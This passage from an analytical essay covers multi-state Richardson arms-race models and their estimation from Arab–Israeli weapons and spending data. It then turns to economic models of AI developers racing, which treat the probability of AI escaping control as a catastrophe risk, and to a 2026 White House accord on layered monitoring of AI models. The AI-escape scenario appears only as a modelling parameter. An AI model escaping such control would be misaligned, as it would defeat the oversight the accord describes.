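u(r + c) < 1

where u is the American reaction to each rival, r is Russia's reaction to the United States and c is China's. If u and r are both 1, any positive c makes the race run away. Less demanding goals leave some room. With u = r = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the dominant eigenvalue is −0.06. If Washington reacted only to Russia, it would be −0.2. These values are invented, but they show that the danger comes from the American and Russian goals together, while China's smaller arsenal tips the balance.

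Critics deny that the United States needs to match anyone. Kristensen and colleagues object to American officials who call China a nuclear "peer", since even a Chinese arsenal of 1,500 warheads would be less than half the size of the present US stockpile. This is a good answer to the claim about peers, but it doesn't quite address the worry about simultaneity, which concerns the combined size of two arsenals rather than China's alone.

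A better answer depends on what the warheads are for. If the United States plans to destroy enemy missiles before they can be launched, every new Chinese silo is another target, and the American reaction coefficient is high. If it only needs to be able to retaliate against each country's cities, industry or armed forces after an attack, the number of targets barely changes when China adds missiles. It then needs enough surviving warheads to retaliate against both countries, and that number is fixed as long as its forces can survive. Trump has said that "you only need about ten", although he also said that deep cuts would be hard for him.

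Missile defence complicates this because it threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. Russia and China have jointly condemned Trump's planned Golden Dome system. In the equations, a shield built against one rival leads both to build more arms, just as a missile that can be aimed at either would.

Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), proposes that all three powers, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would stop the rounds of matching immediately, but it would also preserve the present ratios. China has 17% as many warheads as the United States, and it calls a three-way deal unfair while the American and Russian arsenals are far larger than its own. Japan resented being held to 60% of the American fleet in 1922,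 and it left the treaties as soon as they could expire.

A treaty that covers only the two largest powers leaves the third free to keep building weapons. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Officials blamed Russian violations, but Zagare thinks China was the main reason. The treaty had stopped Washington from answering China's missiles in Asia, and China had never joined it.

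### Stable numbers and dangerous crises

Crisis stability depends on whether any government in a confrontation would be tempted to fire first or to fire on a mistaken warning. This is separate from whether the number of weapons settles, and one can improve while the other worsens.

China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, so launching them takes time. Kristensen and Korda describe a shift towards higher readiness. The Pentagon assesses that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, though nobody outside the government has shown that they carry nuclear warheads. The Pentagon also says that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. This would allow China to launch before the attack arrived.

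A force that can escape destruction in this way may discourage an enemy from striking first, but it also leaves Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Both effects could occur with China's stockpile fixed at 620, in which case the armament matrix would show no change.

The reverse is also possible. If China moved more of its warheads onto submarines that nobody could find, it could safely wait out a false alarm, which might make a crisis less dangerous. But if the United States responded by loading its reserve warheads, the arms race would become less stable.

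## Estimating arms races among several states

The coefficients above for the three nuclear powers are invented, and those in Richardson's 1935 table are his own judgments. Other researchers have tried to measure such coefficients by finding the values that best fit the yearly changes in states' arms. This is hard with two states and harder with four or five, because the coefficients quickly outnumber the years of data.

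### From equations to regressions

Governments publish budgets once a year, so the equations have to move in yearly steps. State i's equation becomes

xᵢ(t) = (1 − αᵢ)xᵢ(t−1) + kᵢ₁x₁(t−1) + … + kᵢₙxₙ(t−1) + gᵢ + eᵢ(t)

where the reactions again leave out i itself. The last term, the error, collects everything that the equation leaves out, such as a coup or a late delivery of aircraft. Ordinary least squares, the simplest kind of regression, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. R² measures the fit: it is the share of the variation in a state's arms that the equation reproduces, and 1 is a perfect fit.

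The coefficient on a state's own arms last year is 1 minus its fatigue coefficient, so an estimate of 0.7 means a fatigue coefficient of 0.3. An estimate above 1 means that a state's own arms lead it to buy more. The race is stable when every eigenvalue of the matrix of yearly coefficients has an absolute value below 1.

These yearly coefficients aren't quite Richardson's, because states can react to each other several times between one budget and the next. For the earlier stable pair with α = 1 and k = 0.4, a regression on yearly arms levels gives an own coefficient of 0.40 and a reaction of 0.15, which would imply α = 0.60 and k = 0.15. The race still appears stable, but both coefficients are wrong. With three states, the regression can even show a rivalry that doesn't exist. If A and C each race only against B, with the same coefficients, A's yearly equation contains a reaction of 0.03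 to C, because C's arms affect B's during the year and B's then affect A's.

### More coefficients for the same few years

Each equation has one coefficient for the state's own arms, one for each rival and one for the grievance:

| States | Coefficients in each equation | Coefficients in the whole model | Years of data that any such model fits perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
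| 10 | 11 | 110 | 12 |

Each state added to the model brings its own series of budgets, but it also adds a coefficient to every other state's equation without adding any years of data to estimate it from. A full model of Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria has six coefficients per equation, and the period between the wars of 1967 and 1973 provides only six year-to-year changes in each state's budget. The model would therefore fit those years perfectly whatever the five governments had spent.

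A high R² is weak evidence in a short arms race. Rattinger (1976) points out in *Econometrics and Arms Races* that with six observations and four explanatory variables, only an R² above 0.99 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Rivals' budgets also tend to rise together. Milstein (1970), in *Soviet and American Influences on the Arab-Israeli Arms Race*, compared Israel's military budgets from 1948 to 1964 with those of five Arab states. The correlation was 0.89 for Egypt, 0.90 for Lebanon and 0.84 for Jordan. A regression explaining Israel's next budget has to separate the effect of Israel's last budget from the effect of Egypt's. Because the correlation between them is 0.89, the margin of error on each coefficient is more than twice what it would be if the two were uncorrelated, and getting the same precision would take nearly five times as much data.

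The regression also gives biased estimates if governments respond within the same year. Suppose A ignores B, while B matches 40% of any change in A's budget, and both budgets get random shocks of the same typical size. An analyst who regresses A's budget on B's for the same year will estimate A's reaction coefficient at 0.34, although its true value is zero. If both coefficients are 0.4, the estimate is 0.69. Milstein recognised this problem and declined to estimate reaction coefficients between Israel and the Arab states.

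A third state can make two others appear to be racing each other. Milstein cites the political scientist Nadav Safran, who thought Egypt's ambition to lead the Arab world made Syria, Jordan and Iraq strengthen their forces. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Syria and Israel ignored each other and armed only against Egypt, each with a reaction coefficient of 0.5 and a fatigue coefficient of 1, while Egypt's arms grew by 10% a year for its own reasons. Both would end up with about 0.45 units of arms for each Egyptian unit. A regression that left out Egypt could fit these data perfectly with Syria and Israel reacting to each other at a coefficient of 1.1 and with fatigue still at 1, which would wrongly imply a runaway race between them. Adding Egypt to the equation wouldn't help here, because all three states' arms grow in fixed proportion and no regression could separate their effects.

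Two more problems bias the estimated fatigue coefficient, in opposite directions. A government that spends more than the equation predicts in one year often does so again the next. Least squares counts some of this persistence as the effect of the state's own arms. If the true own coefficient is 0.5 and half of each year's error carries over to the next, the formula Rattinger gives puts the estimate at 0.8, even with unlimited data. The estimated fatigue coefficient is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, which makes the race look closer to runaway than it is. But in short series whose errors don't persist, the estimated own coefficient tends to be too low, which makes the race look too stable. Rattinger found no research on how large this second bias is in a short series from a runaway race.

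### Counting weapons between the Arab–Israeli wars

Israel fought its neighbours in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, and made peace with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994. Because Israel faced several hostile states that coordinated little with each other, the conflict is a natural test of the equations for more than two parties.

In 1971 J. C. Lambelet published an early econometric study of the Middle East arms race, covering military spending up to 1965. In his model the influences multiply rather than add, so each coefficient gives the percentage response to a 1% change in one influence. The model fit the data impressively well, but many of the coefficients were statistically insignificant because the variables moved together. According to Rattinger's *From War to War to War* (1976), reactions to rivals also appeared weak compared with the effect of economic growth. In Richardson's terms, growth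 lowers fatigue by making arms easier to afford.

Rattinger thought budgets were a poor measure of military strength in the Middle East, because so many weapons arrived as aid, as gifts or in return for political loyalty. He instead counted the tanks, combat aircraft and warships of Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria from 1957 to 1973. To allow for quality, he also scored each weapon by multiplying its speed, payload and combat radius. For the years after 1967, he included troop numbers as well.

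Rattinger treated the periods before and after the 1967 war as separate races, because the war changed the arsenals in a way the equations can't explain. Egypt had 970 tanks in 1966 and 370 in 1967, and its combat aircraft fell from 430 to 225. An equation fitted through 1967 would count these losses as disarmament. An earlier study by Michael Mihalka found almost no Arab–Israeli reaction in combat aircraft from 1949 to 1968. Rattinger suspected that the study had missed the reaction by merging periods in this way.

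To keep the number of coefficients down, most of Rattinger's equations link one state to a single rival, or Israel to the combined Arab total. When errors persisted from year to year, he used generalized least squares, which estimates the persistence and removes it. These are some of the relationships that survived:

| Period | Reaction | Own coefficient | Reaction coefficient | Observations | R² |
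|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–67 | Israeli aircraft to Egyptian aircraft | −0.03 | 0.43 | 9 | 0.99 |
| 1957–67 | Jordanian tanks to Israeli tanks | 2.12 | 0.21 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 1967–73 | Israeli tanks to all Arab tanks | 0.15 | 0.24 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 1967–73 | Israeli tanks to Iraqi tanks | 0.41 | 1.34 | 6 | 0.93 |
| 1967–73 | Israeli army manpower to Iraqi army manpower | 0.00 | 2.20 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1967–73 | Israeli major warships to Syrian ones | 0.02 | 2.48 | 5 | 0.99 |
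| 1967–73 | Syrian major warships to Israeli ones | 1.51 | 0.21 | 5 | 1.00 |

Before 1967, both sides reacted to each other's weapons. Israel built up its air force in response to Egypt's, Syria built up its own in response to Israel's, and the navies on both sides reacted to each other. After 1967, only Israel reacted, apart from a race with Syria in missile boats. Rattinger suggests that Egypt and Syria had already decided on another war and took whatever weapons they could get, regardless of what Israel had. Many other reactions that looked significant with ordinary least squares disappeared when he corrected for persistent errors.

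The surviving estimates are very uncertain. The perfect fit for army manpower uses three coefficients to match four observations. The estimate for Jordan implies that each tank the country owned led it to acquire more than one extra tank the next year, which can't describe a government short of money and suppliers. The two equations for Israeli tanks may describe the same reaction. Iraq had roughly a quarter of the Arab tanks, so a reaction of 0.24 to all of them would look like a reaction of about 1 to Iraq's alone.

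The standard errors are so large that such a fit provides little evidence about stability. In the equation for Israeli and Arab tanks, a 95% interval for the reaction coefficient runs from about −0.05 to 0.53, and the one for Israel's fatigue coefficient runs from about −0.7 to 2.4. Stability requires, among other things, that every state's fatigue coefficient be positive, and this equation can't establish that Israel's was.

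Rattinger estimated 1,080 basic equations. If no state had reacted to any other, roughly 50 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. To address this, he took at most three nearly identical equations from any one set of data, and required both the equation as a whole and its reaction term to be significant. These rules reduce the problem but can't remove it, because there were several hundred sets of data.

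### Who followed whom in military spending

Later researchers mostly went back to spending because they had longer data series for it. Many used Granger causality tests, which check whether one state's past spending improves a forecast of another's that already uses the second state's own past spending. These tests can show which state follows which, but not whether the race is stable. Others looked for cointegration, in which two series drift over time but keep returning to a fixed relationship. In Richardson's equations, that relationship gives the level of spending at which a state's fatigue cancels its reaction and grievance, so its slope is k/α.

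McGuire's *U.S. Assistance, Israeli Allocation, and the Arms Race in the Middle East* (1982) estimated equations for Israel, the Arab states and American aid together. Chen, Feng and Masroori's *Collective Action in the Middle East* (1996) used cointegration to examine whether Israel's neighbours had each relied on the others to arm. Abu-Qarn and Abu-Bader's *On the Dynamics of the Israeli-Arab Arms Race* (2008) applied a newer causality test to four states. Abu-Qarn's *Six decades of the Israeli-Arab conflict* (2008) surveys these and other studies, including those by Michael Beenstock and by Carlos Seiglie and Peter Liu.

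| Study | Years | Arab states | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 1960–79 | Pooled | Arab spending reacts fairly strongly to Israel's, and Israel's only modestly to theirs |
| Chen and colleagues | Before and after 1979 | Separate and pooled | Egypt and Israel react strongly to each other until the late 1970s; Jordan, Lebanon and Syria react weakly |
| Beenstock | 1960–94 | Pooled | Israel follows the Arab states by one method but not by another |
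| Seiglie and Liu | 1948–91 | Separate and in groups, some with Iran | Arab spending mostly follows Israel's, with little or no effect the other way |
| Abu-Qarn and Abu-Bader | 1960–2004 | Separate | Weak effects, mostly from Israel to the Arab states; strongest for Syria, none for Jordan |

Again, a good fit did not guarantee that the equations were reliable. Alex Mintz and Michael Ward found in 1989 that Arab spending helped to drive Israel's, and their equations fitted the data very well. But Abu-Qarn notes that the equations' errors persisted strongly over time, and that the equations took Arab spending as given, which rules out any reaction by the Arab states. In McGuire's equations, nearly all of each year's error carried over to the next.

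Mikael Linden's 1991 study comes closest to measuring stability. In the long run, total Arab spending moved almost one-for-one with Israel's, so k/α for the Arab bloc was about 1. By Richardson's test, the race would then be stable only if Israel's ratio was below 1. Linden found that Israel responded to current changes in Arab spending instead of to its level, and he considered the race rather unstable.

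### Suppliers, the Egyptian peace and unreliable budgets

Most of the spending studies find that the Arab states followed Israel, while Rattinger's weapons counts after 1967 show Israel following the Arab states. American aid could explain much of the difference, since McGuire found that Israel used it to offset rising Arab spending. If Israel acquired 0.24 tanks for every new Arab tank and the United States paid for all of Israel's new tanks, the reaction would appear in a count of tanks but not in Israel's own spending.

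Aid had different effects on different countries' military budgets. In Milstein's figures for 1948 to 1964, an extra million dollars of American economic aid went with a fall of about $440,000 in Israel's military spending. An extra million of Soviet military aid went with a rise of about $1.07 million in Egypt's spending, and an extra million of American military aid went with a rise of $840,000 in Jordan's. He found no such effect for Iraq or Syria and concluded that the superpowers had little control over the race. Beenstock likewise found that American aid had little long-run effect on Israel's spending.

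Suppliers could also limit a state's arms buildup. In Rattinger's estimates, Syria's air force responded to Israel's after a three-year delay, probably because Syria had trouble getting aircraft while it moved towards and away from the Soviet Union. In a regression, a supplier's refusal can be mistaken for fatigue or for a lack of interest in what the rival is doing.

The peace between Egypt and Israel changed their reaction coefficients. Chen and colleagues found a close long-run relationship between the two countries' spending, which in Abu-Qarn's account disappeared after the treaty of 1979. If a state's reaction coefficient is 0.4 for twenty years and zero for the next twenty, fitting a single equation to all forty years may give an estimate near 0.2, which is wrong for both periods. Pooling the Arab states makes this harder to notice, because Egypt's change of policy looks like a weaker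 reaction by all of them.

Syria shows why the period matters. Chen and colleagues find that it was the least responsive to Israel once they allow for the size of each economy, and Singer, in *Testing the Logic of Collective Action in the Military Burden Sharing*, finds that it tried to free ride on the other Arab states between 1960 and 1979. Yet Abu-Qarn and Abu-Bader, using data that run to 2004, find that the strongest links are between Syria and Israel. One explanation is that Syria could rely on Egypt's army until 1979 and had to do more for itself afterwards.

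Bad data could explain some of the rest. When Abu-Qarn wrote the survey, SIPRI had consistent figures only from 1988, so researchers combined figures from older editions despite SIPRI's warning that they might not be comparable. American government estimates probably left out much of what some states spent on weapons. Israel's budget doesn't show the full cost of conscription, under which men serve three years and women two.

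Israel's apparent lead may also come from foresight. If Israeli planners learn that Egypt has ordered aircraft and raise their own budget before Egypt pays for them, Israel's spending rises first. In a causality test, Egypt would then appear to follow Israel, even though Israel was reacting to Egypt.

### Adding rivals into one threat

An analyst can reduce the number of coefficients by adding up the arms of all a state's rivals and estimating one reaction to the total. Each equation then has three coefficients however many rivals there are, so a model of ten states has 30 instead of 110. This method assumes that a unit of arms has the same effect whichever rival owns it, so Asquith's objection to counting a distant American fleet like a nearby German one applies here too. The sum is also the wrong measure if governments arm only against their strongest rival.

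Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used this method for 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. They explained each country's military spending, as a share of GDP, by its income, population, wars and degree of democracy, and by the spending of other countries. They measured other countries' spending in two ways, as the total for the country's rivals and as the total for its "security web". The security web, an idea from the political scientist Robert Rosh, covers all the countries that can affect a country's security, mostly neighbours and regional powers, whether hostile or not.

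Rivals' spending had a small, statistically insignificant positive effect. The security web's effect was positive and highly significant, although this estimate left out most members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact. These results fit poorly with Richardson's equations, in which hostile states should matter most. Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries may copy their neighbours' purchases of new equipment without feeling threatened by them. A regional shock that frightened everyone could produce the same pattern. Dunne and colleagues tried to allow for such shocks by marking the years of the two wars with Iraq, but Iraq isn't in the sample because SIPRI had no figures for it.

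When countries differ, estimating the same coefficients for all of them also pushes the coefficient on last year's spending towards 1. Fatigue then looks too weak, and the race looks closer to runaway than it is. Dunne and colleagues split the countries by income per head and found no obvious pattern in the results.

Such estimates can also mislead when researchers use them to forecast. If each of two countries eventually adds b units for each unit the other holds, Dunne and colleagues give the total effect of one country's extra unit on its own spending as 1/(1 − b). That is correct only if both countries have the same initial increase. If only one does, the effect is 1/(1 − b²). With b = 0.4, this is 1.19 instead of 1.67. If three identical countries all have the initial increase, the effect with the same b is 1/(1 − 2b), or 5, which is three times what the two-country formula gives.

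### Fixing the weights in advance

Spatial panel models replace the separate reaction coefficients with δwᵢⱼ. The analyst fixes each weight wᵢⱼ in advance, which allows for differences between rivals, and estimates only the overall strength δ from the data. With ten states, this leaves one coefficient to estimate instead of 90. George and Sandler used these models to look for free riding in NATO, but outside NATO the weights can link enemies as well as allies.

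In *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (2017), Yesilyurt and Elhorst compared four such models and eight sets of weights, using two data sources for 144 countries between 1993 and 2007. The best weights linked countries that share a border, linked the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to one another, and added one-sided links between those five and every other country. They rejected comparisons of countries in a single year in favour of models that follow each country over time and allow for its spending habits.

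Their sample has more than two thousand country-years, far more than Rattinger's four to nine observations. But most of what a theory of arms races should explain is already built into the weights. If the weights depend only on shared borders, two hostile neighbours get the same weight as two friendly ones. *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures* acknowledges that its own finding, that spending rises with that of neighbours, could reflect either conflict or cooperation. The study therefore also tried linking countries by alliance membership. Skogstad (2015), in *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era*, built special weights for 124 countries over 16 years to examine how governments take others' spending into account.

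Analysts often scale the weights so that each country's add up to 1, which makes its total reaction δ however many neighbours it has. This is the earlier rule of a fixed total reaction shared among all rivals. A study with such weights can't test Martins's limit on the number of nations, because the scaling already assumes that the number of rivals doesn't affect stability.

### Laws or organizing ideas?

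Smith concludes that data over time give limited evidence for equations of Richardson's type whose coefficients stay the same from one period to another. In one of the best cases, the military spending of India and Pakistan in constant dollars seemed to follow such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship appears to have broken down after that, around the time both countries became nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons may have changed what each side needed from its conventional forces, though we can't tell the cause from a single break.

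Even the earlier relationship depends on the approach. Dunne and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Ido Oren that used levels of hostility between India and Pakistan, in which the apparent arms race disappeared. They add that many attempts to find an arms race between Greece and Turkey have produced no clear evidence. *Arms Race Modeling* tested twelve pairs of states that researchers commonly regard as being in arms races and found that, in most pairs, each state's spending was independent of the other's.

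Beckmann and colleagues took the equations literally and tested them against news reports of events in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. The data contradicted an important prediction, and they concluded that the equations are of limited use for modelling how conflicts escalate. This test concerns fighting between two states already at war, so it is weaker evidence about peacetime arms budgets.

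Smith compares Richardson's equations to supply and demand curves, which economists use to decide what to ask and don't treat as exact laws. The equations can likewise help researchers ask who reacts to whom, how quickly and at what cost. Smith thinks this makes them useful even if arms races depend too much on particular decisions to follow general laws. As a description of data, in Smith's view, Richardson's statistical work on the size and frequency of wars has held up much better than the equations.

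Every test of the equations also tests the analyst's choice of measure, delay and control variables, so a failed test never shows which part was wrong. But this defence lets someone who believes in arms races keep changing those choices until the reaction term becomes significant.

Some of the conclusions don't require precise measurements. An economist can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of wheat without knowing the exact slopes of the supply and demand curves. Similarly, the earlier proof that every part of a stable race is stable holds for any positive reaction coefficients. But whether a particular race among four or five states has become unstable depends on the size of the coefficients, and the studies of Israel and its neighbours disagree even about who was reacting to whom.

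## Models of AI races with more than two developers

Economic models of AI races mostly predict how fast developers will go and how likely a disaster is. They don't predict unlimited growth in spending, because a developer can at most put all of its computing power into speed or drop all of its precautions. A race can therefore settle, as a stable Richardson race does, and still carry a very high risk of disaster.

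The economists who build these models assume what each developer wants and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own choice. Because they don't estimate reaction coefficients from past budgets, they avoid the problems of short data series, but their predictions are only as accurate as their assumptions about incentives.

### Safety, capability and enmity

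*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal publication 2016), presented the first such model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

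A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ.
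2. If it wins, it is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. It wins with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

The two are equal when s = μ/(en), which makes the disaster risk 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With more teams, each one is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting safety, but the advantage it gains from cutting safety stays the same.

These are the disaster risks for an enmity of 0.5, from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive:

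| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but the effect reverses when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Then only teams with low capability skimp on precautions. Extra rivals make these teams more careless, but also make it less likely that a low-capability team wins. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8, when the range of capability is nearly four times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The risk is only about 5% by then, so adding teams helps only in races that are already fairly safe.

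The risk is never lower when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows. With n teams, that lead averages μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this to study a pledge by every firm to donate part of the profits if it wins. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering e. With five firms that know each other's capabilities, e = 1 and μ = 1, the disaster risk is 83%. If each firm pledges half of the prize to causes that all of them value 80% as much as having the money themselves, the risk falls to 70%. With two firms, the same pledge lowers it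 from 67% to 45%. Pledging the whole prize would remove the risk, but a firm that had won the race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to enforce the pledge.

### A fixed pool of resources

Models published in 2026 also account for resources and time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. They find that when the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms together devote a larger share of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

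In a simple contest model, each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. Among n equal firms, an extra unit of speed raises a firm's chance in proportion to (n − 1)/n, because the gain comes from its rivals. The firm's own safety work matters only if it is first, which happens with probability 1/n. The incentive for speed relative to safety is therefore proportional to n − 1, and is four times as strong with five firms as with two.

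Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms still race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to be better off than if nobody had.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If having more firms in the race raises that chance to 30%, winning is worth 70 − 90 = −20, but losing is worth −90, because a catastrophe harms the losers too. Each firm would then prefer that nobody build AGI, but would still rather win than lose. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), and Bueno de Mesquita adds that it could explain why some AI executives call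 for regulation while investing billions. A common rule would let them stop racing without leaving AGI to a rival.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly, for two rivals, that the damage from a catastrophe cancels out when each compares going first with going second, because it would strike both whoever caused it. In the example, the expected damage of 90 appears on both sides of the comparison. However, it cancels completely only if the firm's own haste does not change the chance of catastrophe. If speeding up raises that chance, a firm has at least some reason to hold back.

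Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make a market with few firms safer, because the firms can then work on safety as well as speed. A tax on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. The researchers see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and in a public AI project that puts safety first.

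### Three labs and a common rule

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a dangerous "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going faster brings profits sooner and improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. But it leaves less time for safety research, and a loss of control at any lab destroys every lab's business.

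| | Share of compute on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing labs would spend the assumed 50%. The second row is the model's result, the pace the labs would choose if they had to agree on one.

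Gan finds that pace by calculating what another month of delay is worth. At the racing pace, it would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If all the labs slow down together, none falls behind the others, and they lose only a month's interest, or 0.25%. They therefore keep slowing until another month of delay would lower the hazard by only 0.0025.

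A lab that delays alone makes only its own system safer, so its delay brings a third of the benefit of a joint delay. It loses the 0.25% in interest and another 2.5% from falling behind in the contest for the prize. The lab will slow down only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%, so that value has to be at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

Neither part alone explains the race. If the prize went to a random lab regardless of speed, the three would spend 0.33% on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If the prize still depended on speed but each lab took into account all the danger its own research created, they would spend 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33%.

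The gap between 18 and 69 months depends on how dangerous the period is and how quickly safety research advances. If time brought no safety knowledge, a delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69 points.

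The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because 50% is then never the labs' best choice, whatever the reward for speed. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so some fall below that limit. Labs still race with a shorter takeoff if the reward for speed keeps its original value, but the model no longer reproduces the pace it was calibrated to.

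### Why more labs race harder

Gan finds that two labs would spend 11% on capability research and take 27.7 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four or five labs would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and take 14.6 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe. Richardson's equations also have a threshold number of rivals, but beyond it arms grow without bound, whereas in Gan's model spending rises to the 95% maximum and stays there.

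One might expect the fourth lab to make the contest for the prize fiercer. It does add a rival to overtake, but it also lowers everyone's chance of winning and makes the prize a smaller part of what the industry is worth. The formulas show how these effects combine:

| Labs | What a month's delay costs one lab | Value of a month needed, total hazard fixed | Value of a month needed, hazard fixed for each lab |
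|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The loss from a delay hardly changes with the number of labs. The third column rises because Gan assumes that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs it has. Each lab therefore accounts for half of the hazard when there are two labs and a fifth when there are five, so one lab's restraint achieves less as others join.

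Taken literally, this assumption means that opening a new lab makes the existing ones less dangerous. Gan adopts it to separate the labs' incentives from the physical effect of adding another dangerous system. Gan also works out the alternative, shown in the last column, in which each lab remains as dangerous when others are added. Labs then race hardest when there are three of them, and five race no harder than two. But five labs at the same pace as two create two and a half times the cumulative hazard, and Gan finds that the total risk rises with each lab added, up to the five tested.

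The conclusion that more labs are more dangerous therefore holds in both versions, but the claim that each lab races harder doesn't. In both versions a new lab brings its own computing power, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it takes a share of the existing pool. Their model fits the breakup of a large lab better, while Gan's better fits the entry of a well-funded newcomer.

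### Restraint by one lab, and open source

If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would achieve.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up. Gan shows that, for small changes, rivals in a race between N labs slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab has without it. This is always true with two labs, but with three the prize has to be worth more than three times that value, and with four more than eight times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that rivals should slow down after one firm makes a credible commitment to safety, but Gan's result makes this less certain as the number of rivals grows.

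In Gan's model, open source would lead labs to slow voluntarily to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research would also change everyone's arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the full danger against the full benefit.

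This requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes six months late gets a six-month lead, and one that secretly keeps its best findings is racing again. Gan points out that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also covers only the risk of AI escaping control, so it leaves out harm by people who misuse what the labs publish. It shows what removes the incentive to race, but it isn't a good argument for publishing everything today.

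### The White House accord

Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

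Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It contains no penalties, though it allows that laws might follow. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire their external auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

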